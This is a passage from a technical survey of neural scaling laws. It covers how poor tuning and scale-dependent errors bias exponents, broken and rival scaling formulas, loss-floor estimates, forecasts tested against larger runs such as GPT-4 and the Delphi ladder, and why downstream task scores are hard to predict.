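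Lourie and colleagues predict the loss of a model whose size and data are known, while Pearce and Song predict which size is best for a budget. Counting model size differently can leave the loss forecast almost unchanged, because the fitted α shifts to compensate. In Lourie and colleagues' standard ladder, size grows about ninefold from the smallest to the largest fitted model when the head and attention are included, but more than a hundredfold when both are left out. The second range is about twice as wide on a log scale, so an exponent roughly half as large gives the same fall in loss.

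That adjustment changes the allocation, because a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5. If α halves and β stays the same, a rises to 0.67. In the limit where nearly all the parameters are in the embedding, α drops to a third of its original value and a rises to 0.75, which is close to the 0.76 that Pearce and Song's equation gives for the smallest models. The two findings are therefore compatible. In Li and colleagues' refits of Porian and colleagues' data, leaving embeddings out of N also changed the allocation substantially, and the discrepancy grew with scale.

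Learning-rate decay barely changed the allocation exponent in Porian and colleagues' experiments, but Lourie and colleagues report that it cut the mean squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%. Researchers should therefore test how a choice affects the particular forecast they need.

### Errors that change with scale

Most of the mistakes in this section did far more harm to the results of small models than to those of large ones. This is why they changed the exponent. Suppose the true excess loss is K·C^(−g), and poor tuning raises it by 5% at every scale. The fit then returns a K that is 5% too high and the correct exponent. But if poor tuning multiplies the excess loss by a factor that shrinks as C^(−s), the measured curve is proportional to

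C^(−g) · C^(−s) = C^(−(g+s))

This is still a perfect power law, so the residuals look normal even though the exponent is wrong by s. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same contrast when they deliberately distorted model sizes.

The five-run example from the section on theory shows how poor tuning at small budgets can bias a forecast. Its budgets run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and its target is 10²²·⁵ FLOPs. If poor tuning raises the excess loss by 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0%, from the smallest budget to the largest, the fitted line falls too steeply and the forecast is about 5% too low, even though none of the measurements is too low.

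More runs of the same kind reduce the noise in the forecast but not its bias. If single runs vary by 2%, the forecast has a standard error of about 4.5%, so a 5% bias is hard to distinguish from noise. With 100 random seeds at each budget, the standard error drops to 0.45% and the 95% confidence interval narrows to plus or minus 0.9%. The forecast is still 5% too low, so the interval excludes the correct value.

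Errors in the estimated best model size affect the exponent in the same way. Porian and colleagues' largest compute budget is 2,048 times their smallest. If the estimate is correct at the largest budget but too small by a factor of 2.1 at the smallest, the fitted exponent is too high by 0.1, since 2,048^0.1 is about 2.1.

The bias can also go in the other direction. If a team tunes its small models and copies their settings to larger ones, the large models may perform worse than they could, which makes the curve look too shallow. Choosing the best of many runs adds a smaller error, because the best run is partly lucky and its loss is therefore too low. If small models get many more runs than large ones, this error will be slightly larger at small sizes.

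One remedy is to tune every model size until further search stops improving it. The smallest models need the most trials, but each of those trials uses the least compute. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so by Lourie and colleagues' figures a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Porian and colleagues' search used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ for one of their constant-rate scaling experiments. They later judged that a search limited to models of up to 57 million parameters would have led to similar settings with 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a tenth of what that experiment used.

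## Breaks, changes of regime and rival formulas

Even a well-tuned ladder gives a bad forecast if the curve changes shape beyond the largest run. A break is a scale at which the exponent or the form of the curve changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats a power law as a local description of the data because slopes can differ between ranges of scale.

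### What bends a scaling curve

A model that is very small, or has seen very little data, does no better than guessing, so many curves start with a plateau. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, measured errors over grids of model and dataset sizes for six image datasets and three text datasets. The following formula covered both the plateau and the later power law:

error = ε₀·u / √(u² + η²)

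Here ε₀ is the error from guessing (0.9 for ten equally common classes), and η sets where the plateau ends. The quantity u has the same form as the Chinchilla formula. The error stays near ε₀ while u is much larger than η, and becomes proportional to u once u is much smaller than η, giving a power law with a floor.

Rosenfeld fitted this formula to ImageNet runs with at most 1/16 of the full model's parameters and 1/8 of the images. Its predictions for larger runs differed from the measured errors by 4.5% on average. Extrapolation could fail when the small runs were still doing little better than guessing, because such runs contain little information about the later slope.

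At the other end, the loss levels off as it approaches its floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that omitting the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half its proper size. Omitting it can also worsen forecasts. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) provides a benchmark of about 90 learning curves, each fitted up to half its largest scale and tested on the rest. For five language models of 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, a pure power law missed the held-out losses by 0.6% to 1.7%, while a power law with a floor missed by 0.03% to 0.17%, according to the tables in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). Each of these curves follows one model as its training data grow, so the floor includes the penalty for that model's limited size.

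A shortage of text can also bend the curve, because developers then train on the same text several times. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, restate a formula by Muennighoff and colleagues that replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number:

D_eff = U·[1 + r·(1 − e^(−R/r))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and r is a fitted constant. Each extra pass adds less than the one before. If r were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 times the unique text, and 40 passes only 10.8 times. The loss therefore flattens while compute keeps rising. On runs released by Muennighoff's team, this formula had a typical held-out error of 6.2%, compared with 0.8% for a more flexible formula from Caballero and colleagues. In Muennighoff's formula, more training never raises the loss, so the formula cannot describe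 a model that overfits.

In double descent, the test loss falls as models grow, rises over some range of sizes, and then falls again. Caballero and colleagues replot an example from 2021, in which transformers trained to translate got worse and then better again as their width increased. A ladder of model sizes that ended where the loss was rising would suggest that larger models were worse.

Changing the training recipe can also alter the scaling curve. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict how a robot's actions will change what its cameras see. In the last phase of training, the original recipe had each model predict two steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. A new recipe used ten steps and some sharper images. It used more compute per training step and was more efficient only above about 10²¹ FLOPs,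 where it reached clearly lower errors. The fitted error floor was also lower. A curve fitted to small models trained with the old recipe would not have predicted the new recipe's results.

Some researchers expect recipe changes to have milder effects than this. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that changes in architecture or data alter a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponents. If that were true of two recipes with the same floor, their excess losses would form parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the better recipe would save the same share of compute at every scale.

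Optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters, do not seem to behave this way. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compared several on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute advantage of the paper's own optimizer, ADANA, over the standard AdamW grew with scale to about 40%, while the advantages of two other optimizers shrank. This does not refute the universality hypothesis, which concerns architecture and data. Tuning may explain part of the result, because the largest models used learning rates extrapolated from smaller ones.

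*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more extreme contrast. Across six versions of a test problem, the R² of a log-log fit fell from 0.985 to 0.251 for plain gradient descent, but stayed above 0.98 for two more elaborate optimizers. The paper attributes the drop to a bend in the curve as the exponent approaches zero. R² is a poor test of this because it also falls when a curve is nearly flat, with little trend to explain.

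### The broken neural scaling law

Instead of modelling each cause separately, Caballero and colleagues use a general formula for curves with breaks. Similar formulas are common in astrophysics. With n breaks, the broken neural scaling law is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

where the product runs over the breaks, i = 1 to n. The measure of performance is y, and x is whatever is being scaled, such as parameters, data or compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches at very large scale, like E in the Chinchilla formula. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its first slope. With no breaks, the product disappears and leaves an ordinary power law with a floor.

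Each break adds three parameters:

- dᵢ is the scale at which the break occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in slope. Far below dᵢ, the factor in the product is close to 1. Far above, it is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), so a single break changes the slope from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁).
- fᵢ is the width of the break. The term (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) rises from 0.1 to 10 as x goes from dᵢ·10^(−fᵢ) to dᵢ·10^(fᵢ). With f = 1, that takes two orders of magnitude in x. With f = 0.1, it takes a factor of only 1.6.

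A curve with one break has six parameters, and one with two breaks has nine. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the curve rises after the first break, and a second break can turn it down again, so the formula can fit double descent.

On the benchmark from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the broken law had the lowest held-out error on 69% of 72 image tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The next best of four simpler formulas was best on 14% and 10%. Some gains were large. For one network classifying ImageNet pictures after ten examples per class, the broken law's error was 0.7%, compared with 13% for a power law with a floor. But on one task from another image collection, the broken law's error was 19% and the power law's was 8%.

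Most of these tasks measure classification error, which has a ceiling at the level of random guessing and whose scaling curve often bends. The benefit was much smaller for language-model loss. There, the broken law beat a power law with a floor on four of the five models, but the largest improvement was from 0.17% to 0.10%.

The benchmark also tests only short extrapolations, since the held-out points reach just twice the largest fitted scale. Caballero and colleagues show individual curves that extend much further, including one to more than 100,000 times the fitted range. For tasks from the GPT-3 paper, they fitted seven model sizes and predicted an eighth that was more than ten times larger. Seven points barely constrain a six-parameter curve, and Caballero and colleagues note that seven were not enough for many other tasks because the results were too noisy. The successful plots show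 that long extrapolation can work, but not how often it does.

### Breaks that nobody can foresee

The formula's limits are clearest in an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. They used training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged results over more than 1,000 random seeds at each size. As the training set grew, performance improved slowly until a sharp break at about 415 examples, then much faster. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fitted data included training sets of at least 720 examples.

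To test whether noise was the cause, they repeated the fit on noise-free data generated from the fitted curve. The fit still needed points up to at least 415 examples, almost exactly at the break.

The formula shows why. Suppose the exponent changes by 0.05 at scale d, and the largest run in the ladder is at d/2. If the break is smooth (f = 1), the curve at that run already differs from the old power law by 2%. If it is sharp (f = 0.1), the difference is 0.0005%, far smaller than the variation between random seeds.

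Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest fitted run. Running more seeds would not help. Even when the fitted runs have already passed a sharp break, those below it are often little help in estimating the slope above it. In their 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues reach the same conclusion for formulas with several inputs, where some of the fitted runs must lie close to each break.

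### Does a flexible formula explain anything?

One objection to the broken law is that it can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, so a close fit is no evidence that it is right. Caballero and colleagues agree that the law is this flexible, but reply that it should be judged by its error on held-out data and that most curves need few breaks.

Their later work supports the reply. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* compares four formulas that can all approximate the same set of curves, given enough breaks. The version with the most built-in structure, such as separate limits for too few parameters and too little data, had the lowest error on 61% of the image tasks and eight of the nine language tasks. If only flexibility mattered, the four formulas should extrapolate about equally well.

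Independent results are less favourable. Zholus and colleagues fitted four formulas to the best results of robot models with up to 2 billion parameters, then predicted those of models with 4 and 8 billion. One formula lets the exponent change steadily with compute:

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

This makes log(L − E) a quadratic function of log C, like the curve biologists fitted to metabolic rates. The table gives held-out errors in units of 0.001, for a measure that is around 0.2 in the largest models.

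| Formula | Real robot | Simulated kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Quadratic | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The broken law beat the plain power law in both settings, but the quadratic did better with two fewer parameters, and the unified law was the worst of the four on the simulated data. (For task scores, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a trained neural network extrapolated better than the broken law.)

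With the coefficients that Zholus and colleagues report, even the winning quadratic formula implies that below about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, more compute makes the models worse. That threshold is below the smallest run, which used 2 × 10¹⁹. For the simulated kitchen, the plain power law and the quadratic give nearly the same error at 10²² FLOPs, 0.201 and 0.203, but at 10²⁴ they give 0.153 and 0.175. The quadratic matches the runs with 4 and 8 billion parameters better, but those runs can't show that its curvature continues to 10²⁴ FLOPs.

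Held-out runs also become a weaker test of a formula once someone has used them to choose it. Zholus and colleagues picked the quadratic because it did best on their largest models, so its error on those models is a slightly low estimate of its error on new ones. A stricter procedure, which Caballero and colleagues recommend for choosing the number of breaks, uses three groups of runs. Researchers fit each candidate formula to the smallest runs, choose between the candidates on the next largest, then refit the chosen formula to both groups and test it on the largest runs.

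### Chinchilla, Farseer and Skaling

The formulas above mostly describe loss as a function of one quantity. For model size and data together, the Chinchilla formula has newer competitors.

Farseer, which a team led by Houyi Li proposed in 2025, lets the effect of data depend on model size:

L = g(N) + h(N)·D^(−β(N))

Each of the functions g, h and β has the form exp(p·N^q + r), with its own values of p, q and r, so the formula has nine parameters. Videau and colleagues need only six for theirs, which they call Skaling:

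L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, extra data help a large model more than a small one.

They motivate the change with a test that does not depend on particular exponents. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D measures how the benefit of extra data changes with model size, and it is exactly zero for any formula that adds the two penalties. They estimated it by fitting small polynomials to neighbouring runs. It was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, as expected if k is below 1.

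Videau and colleagues compared the three formulas on 404 runs from the Farseer project and 134 of their own. The table gives the average percentage error on runs they left out of the fit.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data: larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer data: more tokens | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer data: larger in both | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
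| Own data: larger models | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Own data: more tokens | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Own data: larger in both | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

A further test on the Farseer data grouped runs by tokens per parameter and held out the eight highest-compute runs in each of 14 groups. The average error was 0.60% for Skaling, 0.80% for Farseer and 2.34% for Chinchilla. Fitting a separate power law to each ratio gave an error of 0.99%, but near the optimal ratios this was slightly more accurate than Skaling (0.77% against 0.88%). A developer who wants a forecast at only one near-optimal ratio therefore gains little from the more complicated formula.

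Skaling's advantage is less certain in the longest extrapolations. On the Farseer data the three formulas almost tied, and the 0.70% figure on the team's own data comes from three runs. The comparison may also understate Farseer's accuracy, because its nine parameters are hard to fit. Videau and colleagues tried several optimizers, including the Farseer project's own procedure, and Farseer's errors still varied a lot between repeated fits. On the original Chinchilla measurements and a set of code models, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and Skaling was about as accurate as the Chinchilla formula.

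The choice of formula has a large effect on the recommended allocation of compute. When extrapolated ten times beyond the Farseer data, the Skaling and Chinchilla fits give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by about a factor of ten. Skaling's optimal ratio falls as compute grows when the formula is fitted to the Farseer data, but rises when it is fitted to the Skaling team's own data.

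### Two good fits, two different floors

The formulas also give different estimates of the irreducible loss, E. On the Farseer data, E was 0.45 in the Chinchilla fit and 0.03 in the Skaling fit. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the loss can fall almost to zero. A k below 1 makes the penalties shrink more slowly at large scale, which can flatten the curve in the same way as a higher E. None of the runs was large enough to distinguish between these explanations.

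Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found an even starker disagreement. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code, then fitted both the Chinchilla and Farseer formulas. The average fitting errors were similar, at 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer, but the estimated irreducible loss was 0.219 with Chinchilla and zero with Farseer.

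They then trained three larger runs as a test.

| Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Chinchilla error | Farseer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.257 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.254 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.259 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Farseer was closer each time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gains from scaling code models may have no theoretical limit. The test cannot support that, because all three measured losses are well above both floors, and the runs go at most 1.7 times beyond the fitted models in size and 4.4 times in data.

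The forecasts from the two fitted equations diverge as scale increases. For a model ten times as large as the first test model, trained on ten times as many tokens, Chinchilla gives a loss of 0.24 and Farseer gives 0.20. At 100 times both quantities, the forecasts are 0.23 and 0.09. The Farseer equation also implies that a large enough model would reach almost zero loss however little data it was trained on, which cannot be right. Its better predictions are evidence for its shape near the data, but the minimum loss it implies is a by-product of the functions that the Farseer team chose.

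### How to look for a bend

The simplest check is to plot the residuals against scale, which Zhao and Ren recommend doing before committing a larger budget. When a formula has two inputs, the plot should include both. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995 inside the Farseer grid, but its residuals formed a saddle, positive in two opposite corners and negative in the other two.

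To see whether the exponent drifts, one can refit the law in a moving window, for example to the three smallest runs, then to the second, third and fourth smallest, and so on. Neighbouring windows share runs, so their estimates are not independent. One can also add a squared term, as in the quadratic formula above, and test whether its coefficient differs from zero.

The Akaike criterion, corrected for small samples, penalizes extra parameters severely when there are few runs. With 12 runs, a broken power law with one break would have to reduce the sum of squared residuals more than tenfold to score better than a power law with a floor. With 100 runs, a reduction of about 7% would be enough. The comparison should also include plausible alternatives. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the squared error of power laws with a floor was usually 5 to 100 times smaller than that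 of exponential curves, but this does not rule out a power law with a mild bend.

Holding out the largest runs tests how well a fitted curve extrapolates. For example, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted its error rate with a power law that levels off at a floor. An exponent of −0.24 fitted best, but several others fitted almost as well. The curve with an exponent of −0.40 best predicted the results at 1 to 2 billion examples.

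### A bend that a short ladder hides

A small example shows how weak all these checks can be. Take the ladder from the section on theory, with five runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, a known floor and random variation of 2% in each run's excess loss. Let u be log₁₀(C/10¹⁹), so that u goes from −1 to 1, and let the true curve be

log₁₀(L − E) = log₁₀ 1.3 − 0.15·u + 0.005·u²

The exponent is −0.15 in the middle of the ladder and weakens by 0.01 with every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line fitted to noise-free data from this curve has residuals of at most 0.6%, less than a third of the noise.

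The other checks do no better:

- The three smallest runs give an exponent of −0.155 and the three largest give −0.145. The difference of 0.010 has a standard error of 0.021.
- The coefficient of the squared term is about half its own standard error. A test at the 5% level would detect the bend only about 8% of the time, hardly more than its rate of false alarms.
- The corrected Akaike penalty for the quadratic is infinite with only five runs, so the straight line always wins.
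- A line through the four smallest runs predicts the fifth 1.4% too low on average, but noise alone would typically cause a miss of 3.2%.

At 10²² FLOPs, 100 times the largest budget, the bend makes the straight line underestimate the excess loss. The line's forecast averages 0.464, but the true value is 0.512. Reaching the forecast loss would take 2.3 times the planned compute. The line's nominal 95% confidence interval, about plus or minus 8%, would contain the true value only 29% of the time.

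Detecting this bend 80% of the time would take about 27 seeds at each budget, or 135 runs in all. Five runs would also be enough if they covered 4.6 orders of magnitude, but extending the ladder that far upwards would take it past the target, leaving nothing to forecast, and extending it downwards would add tiny models that are hard to tune and may still be near the initial plateau.

The bend is even harder to identify when the floor is unknown, because underestimating the floor by about 0.21 would produce almost the same curvature within the ladder. That error is smaller than the estimated floor's standard error, which was 0.37 in the earlier calculation for these five budgets.

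With these five runs, the straight line usually gives a better forecast than the quadratic, even though the quadratic is the correct formula. Fitting the quadratic would remove the bias but raise the standard error at 10²² FLOPs from 4% to 19%. The straight line's typical error, counting both bias and noise, is about 10%.

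## Forecasts tested against larger models

The most direct way to test whether a scaling law extrapolates is to forecast the result of a larger run and compare the forecast with the actual result. Tests on held-out runs do this after the runs have finished. A forecast published before the large run ends is stronger evidence, because nobody can adjust the formula after seeing the result.

### Early tests

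In 2022 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by their extrapolation error. Earlier papers had mostly reported the best-fitting parameters, which can produce poor forecasts, as the team found with its own image model.

They also tested formulas on an artificial task with a known floor. They drew random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled each point by which side of a plane it lay on, and flipped 20% of the labels, so no classifier could get its error below 20%. As the training data grew, the error of a simple classifier went through a plateau, a transition and finally a power law. A power law with a floor gave the right curve only if all the fitted points came from the final stage. The team's own formula also covers the plateau, and it worked wherever the data began:

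(ε − ε_∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^a = b·x^c

Here ε is the error with x training examples, ε₀ is the error from guessing, and ε_∞ is the floor. With a = 0, this is the usual power law with a floor.

The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) describes a far longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. According to the report, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any results from the run, and the final loss matched the forecast with high accuracy. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, an error of 0.01 in the exponent would change the predicted loss above the floor by about 10%.

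Outsiders cannot check how accurate the forecast of GPT-4's loss was. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" includes a graph but no numerical error, fitted coefficients or table of losses. It gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and omits the model's size, training data and training method. The loss was also measured on OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can reproduce the measurement.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The report says the predictions held up well except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. It also says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

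### A thousand laws fitted to published models

A single successful forecast gives little idea of how large the error usually is. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), by Leshem Choshen and colleagues, collected results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. The data included 1.9 million measurements of loss and task performance, according to *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department. The team scored each law by its absolute relative error, which is the gap between the predicted and observed loss of a large model, divided by the observed loss.

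MIT EECS puts the best error one can expect at about 4%, because of variation between random seeds, and describes forecasts with errors of up to 20% as still useful for decisions. Both errors correspond to large differences in compute. On Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted Chinchilla curve, a compute-optimal model with Chinchilla's budget has a loss of about 1.98, of which only 0.16 is above the irreducible floor. With a tenth of the compute, the curve gives a loss 4% higher. A loss 20% lower would be below the floor. An error of 4% may be small enough to tell a promising model family from a poor one, but it is too large for choosing between two similar recipes.

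Choshen's team found several ways to improve the forecasts:

- Using checkpoints from the middle of training, as well as final losses, made the forecasts substantially more accurate.
- Other things being equal, models close in size to the target gave the best estimates.
- Several small models were sometimes more useful than one large model, because seeds vary so much.
- A single model from a new family was often enough if the other parameters came from families that had already been studied.

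Borrowing parameters from other model families works because different families often have similar, though not identical, scaling curves. The borrowed parameters add information that a short ladder of models lacks, most obviously about the loss floor. But they bias the forecast if the new family scales differently, and whether it does is often what the developer wants to find out.

These error rates are probably higher than a careful team should expect. Most of the 485 models were not built as ladders, so size may vary together with data, learning rate and other choices. But the study fitted laws systematically to everything it had collected, so it gives a better idea of typical performance than a handful of announced successes.

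### The Delphi ladder

"Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit", by Will Held and the Marin community (2026), describes the Delphi ladder, which the Marin project built for forecasting. The fitted runs used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The largest test run, a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, used 10²³ FLOPs, about 333 times the compute of the largest fitted run. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the fitted models, the team registered its forecast in advance and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

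*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) later compared several forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs: three at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. All the methods Li and Liu fitted themselves used the same 81 small runs. They measured each forecast's error in predicting the average loss on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, fitted by Li and Liu | 0.149 |
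| Delphi team's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Chinchilla formula, with residuals predicted by TabPFN | 0.009 |

Delphi's training recipe probably helped every method, because it guards against errors that change with scale, such as those from badly tuned small models. Every run used the same architecture, optimizer and data mixture, and fixed rules set the hyperparameters at each scale. One rule halves the learning rate for each tenfold increase in training tokens. The team had also run 3,737 trials to study the optimizer's settings.

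But the recipe cannot explain why one forecast was eight times as accurate as another on the same runs. Li and Liu do not explain the gap either, though their best result contains a clue. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables to predict missing values in a new table from its complete rows. From the residuals of their Chinchilla fit to the small runs, TabPFN predicted the residuals of the large ones, which removed 94% of the error. The small-run residuals could not have been so informative if they were pure noise, so the Chinchilla fit must have missed a pattern already in the small runs.

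Either the formula has the wrong shape for these runs or the fitting procedure produced poor parameters. The second is plausible because Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits of this formula can give very different forecasts on the Delphi ladder. The team's task was probably also easier. Its recipe sets the model size and number of tokens for each budget, so the team only had to fit loss against compute, without separating the effects of N and D.

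*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the same weakness when it fitted the Chinchilla formula to DeepMind's IsoFLOP runs. The formula matched the losses well when fitted to all the runs, even at the largest compute budgets. But when it was fitted only to lower-compute runs, its predictions for higher-compute runs got worse as the gap in compute grew.

The 0.2% error may be partly luck. At a loss of about 2.3, it would be at most 0.005 nats. If the two reports refer to the same forecast and the same loss, the other six runs must have had an average error of about 0.02, although they were closer to the fitted range. TabPFN's errors instead grew with compute, from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOPs to 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. Its average error was therefore lower, but it may have been less accurate than the team's forecast on the only run that tested the full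 extrapolation. Li and Liu also made their comparison after the results were known, while the team had committed to its forecast beforehand.

### From an error in loss to an error in compute

An error of 0.018 nats sounds small, but developers pay for compute, so it helps to convert one into the other. Suppose the excess loss, L − E, falls as C^(−g), and a run finishes with a loss that is Δ higher than forecast. The amount of compute that would normally give this loss is smaller than the amount actually used by a factor of

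(1 + Δ/(L − E))^(1/g)

where L is the forecast loss. If the loss is lower than forecast by Δ, the run did as well as one with more compute, by a factor of (1 − Δ/(L − E))^(−1/g).

Li and Liu do not report a loss floor or an exponent for Delphi, so the estimates here use the refitted Chinchilla curve. Its exponent g is 0.178, and its excess loss is 0.32 at 10²² FLOPs, the middle of the three test budgets. An error of 0.018 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in compute in either direction. An error of 0.149 nats corresponds to a factor of 8 if the loss is higher than forecast and about 30 if it is lower. These factors are only a rough guide because Delphi's text and architecture differ from Chinchilla's.

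As the curve flattens, a forecasting method whose error in loss stays constant becomes less accurate at estimating how much compute developers need. At 10²³ FLOPs, the same 0.018 nats corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute.

### Shorter tests and longer projections

A successful test supports a forecast only over roughly the range it covers. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, studied models that gain layers during training. They trained one with 7.4 billion parameters at eight times the largest compute budget used in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. They estimate that an ordinary transformer would have needed 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss. They project that this advantage will grow to 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 67,000 times the largest fitted budget. The test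 run is good evidence that the curve continues for another factor of eight, but weak evidence for the projected advantage, which depends on the difference between two exponents holding out to 10²⁵ FLOPs.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about further training of the Delphi models on mathematics, fits a power law with a floor to the results for base models of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and checks the forecasts at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs. The forecasts get worse when readers remove the largest fitted models. Readers can also switch to a straight line on logarithmic axes to see the effect of leaving out the floor.

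### Updating the forecast during the run

A developer can also revise a forecast once the large run has begun. Li and Liu tried this on Marin's "Hero Run", which trains a model that uses about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. On 25 August 2026, they froze a forecast based on four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the Hero Run. They then compared it with the next 14 evaluations, the last of which came 14.61% of the way through the run.

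TabPFN's forecast, which used the start of the larger run as well as the four smaller runs, had a mean error of 0.022 nats. Marin's official scaling law, fitted only to the smaller runs, had an error of 0.058. TabPFN's error was 0.079 when it also had only the smaller runs, so the improvement came from data from the start of the larger run. A forecast that needs those data cannot help anyone decide whether to launch the run. The 14 evaluations are also successive measurements of one model, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 separate runs.

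The benefit was less consistent on Delphi. When Li and Liu added the first 20% of each large run to the data, the average error over the rest of each run fell by 56%, but the forecasts improved for only four of the seven runs.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

Developers would prefer to forecast performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions and writing programs, rather than training loss, because people use language models for these tasks. But scores on these tasks can stay flat while the loss improves steadily. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. The model solves 0.1% of such problems if that probability is 50%, 11% if it is 80%, and 60% if it is 95%. Small models may therefore all score close to zero, or close to the score from guessing on multiple-choice tests, which leaves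 no trend to extrapolate.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a simple law works. They used results for 46 tasks that Samir Gadre's team had published in 2024. A task counted as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x is the loss on a validation text, which the models have not trained on. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. The others fell into five groups: on some, larger models did worse; on others, scores rose and then fell, were very noisy, had no trend or jumped suddenly.

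The main text gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so other researchers might classify some tasks differently. A different formula can also predict a sudden jump if some of the fitted models are already past the jump. The 39% therefore measures how often one family of simple curves works on one set of models. It is still a useful warning, because the tasks are mostly well-known benchmarks and nobody chose them for scaling irregularly.

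### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

The choice of validation text can change which training data look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that includes computer code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, both groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text and worse with code.

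The models' task scores stayed the same in these comparisons, and only the validation loss on the horizontal axis changed. Models trained on RedPajama have seen far more code than those trained on C4, so at equal loss on code, a C4 model is likely to be better at English. The reverse happens when C4 is the validation text, because models trained on similar pages reach a lower loss on it. This is probably why the ranking flips, and it means that a curve of score against loss is a poor way to compare training data. The problem is smaller for forecasts within one ladder if the training data is kept fixed.

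Experimental details also affect the trends. Lourie and colleagues evaluated 200 checkpoints from a second project, DataDecide, which shares ten of the tasks, and found clearly different trends on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first project, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

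Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice and say that better measurement methods could make task scores more predictable.

### Better metrics and two-stage forecasts

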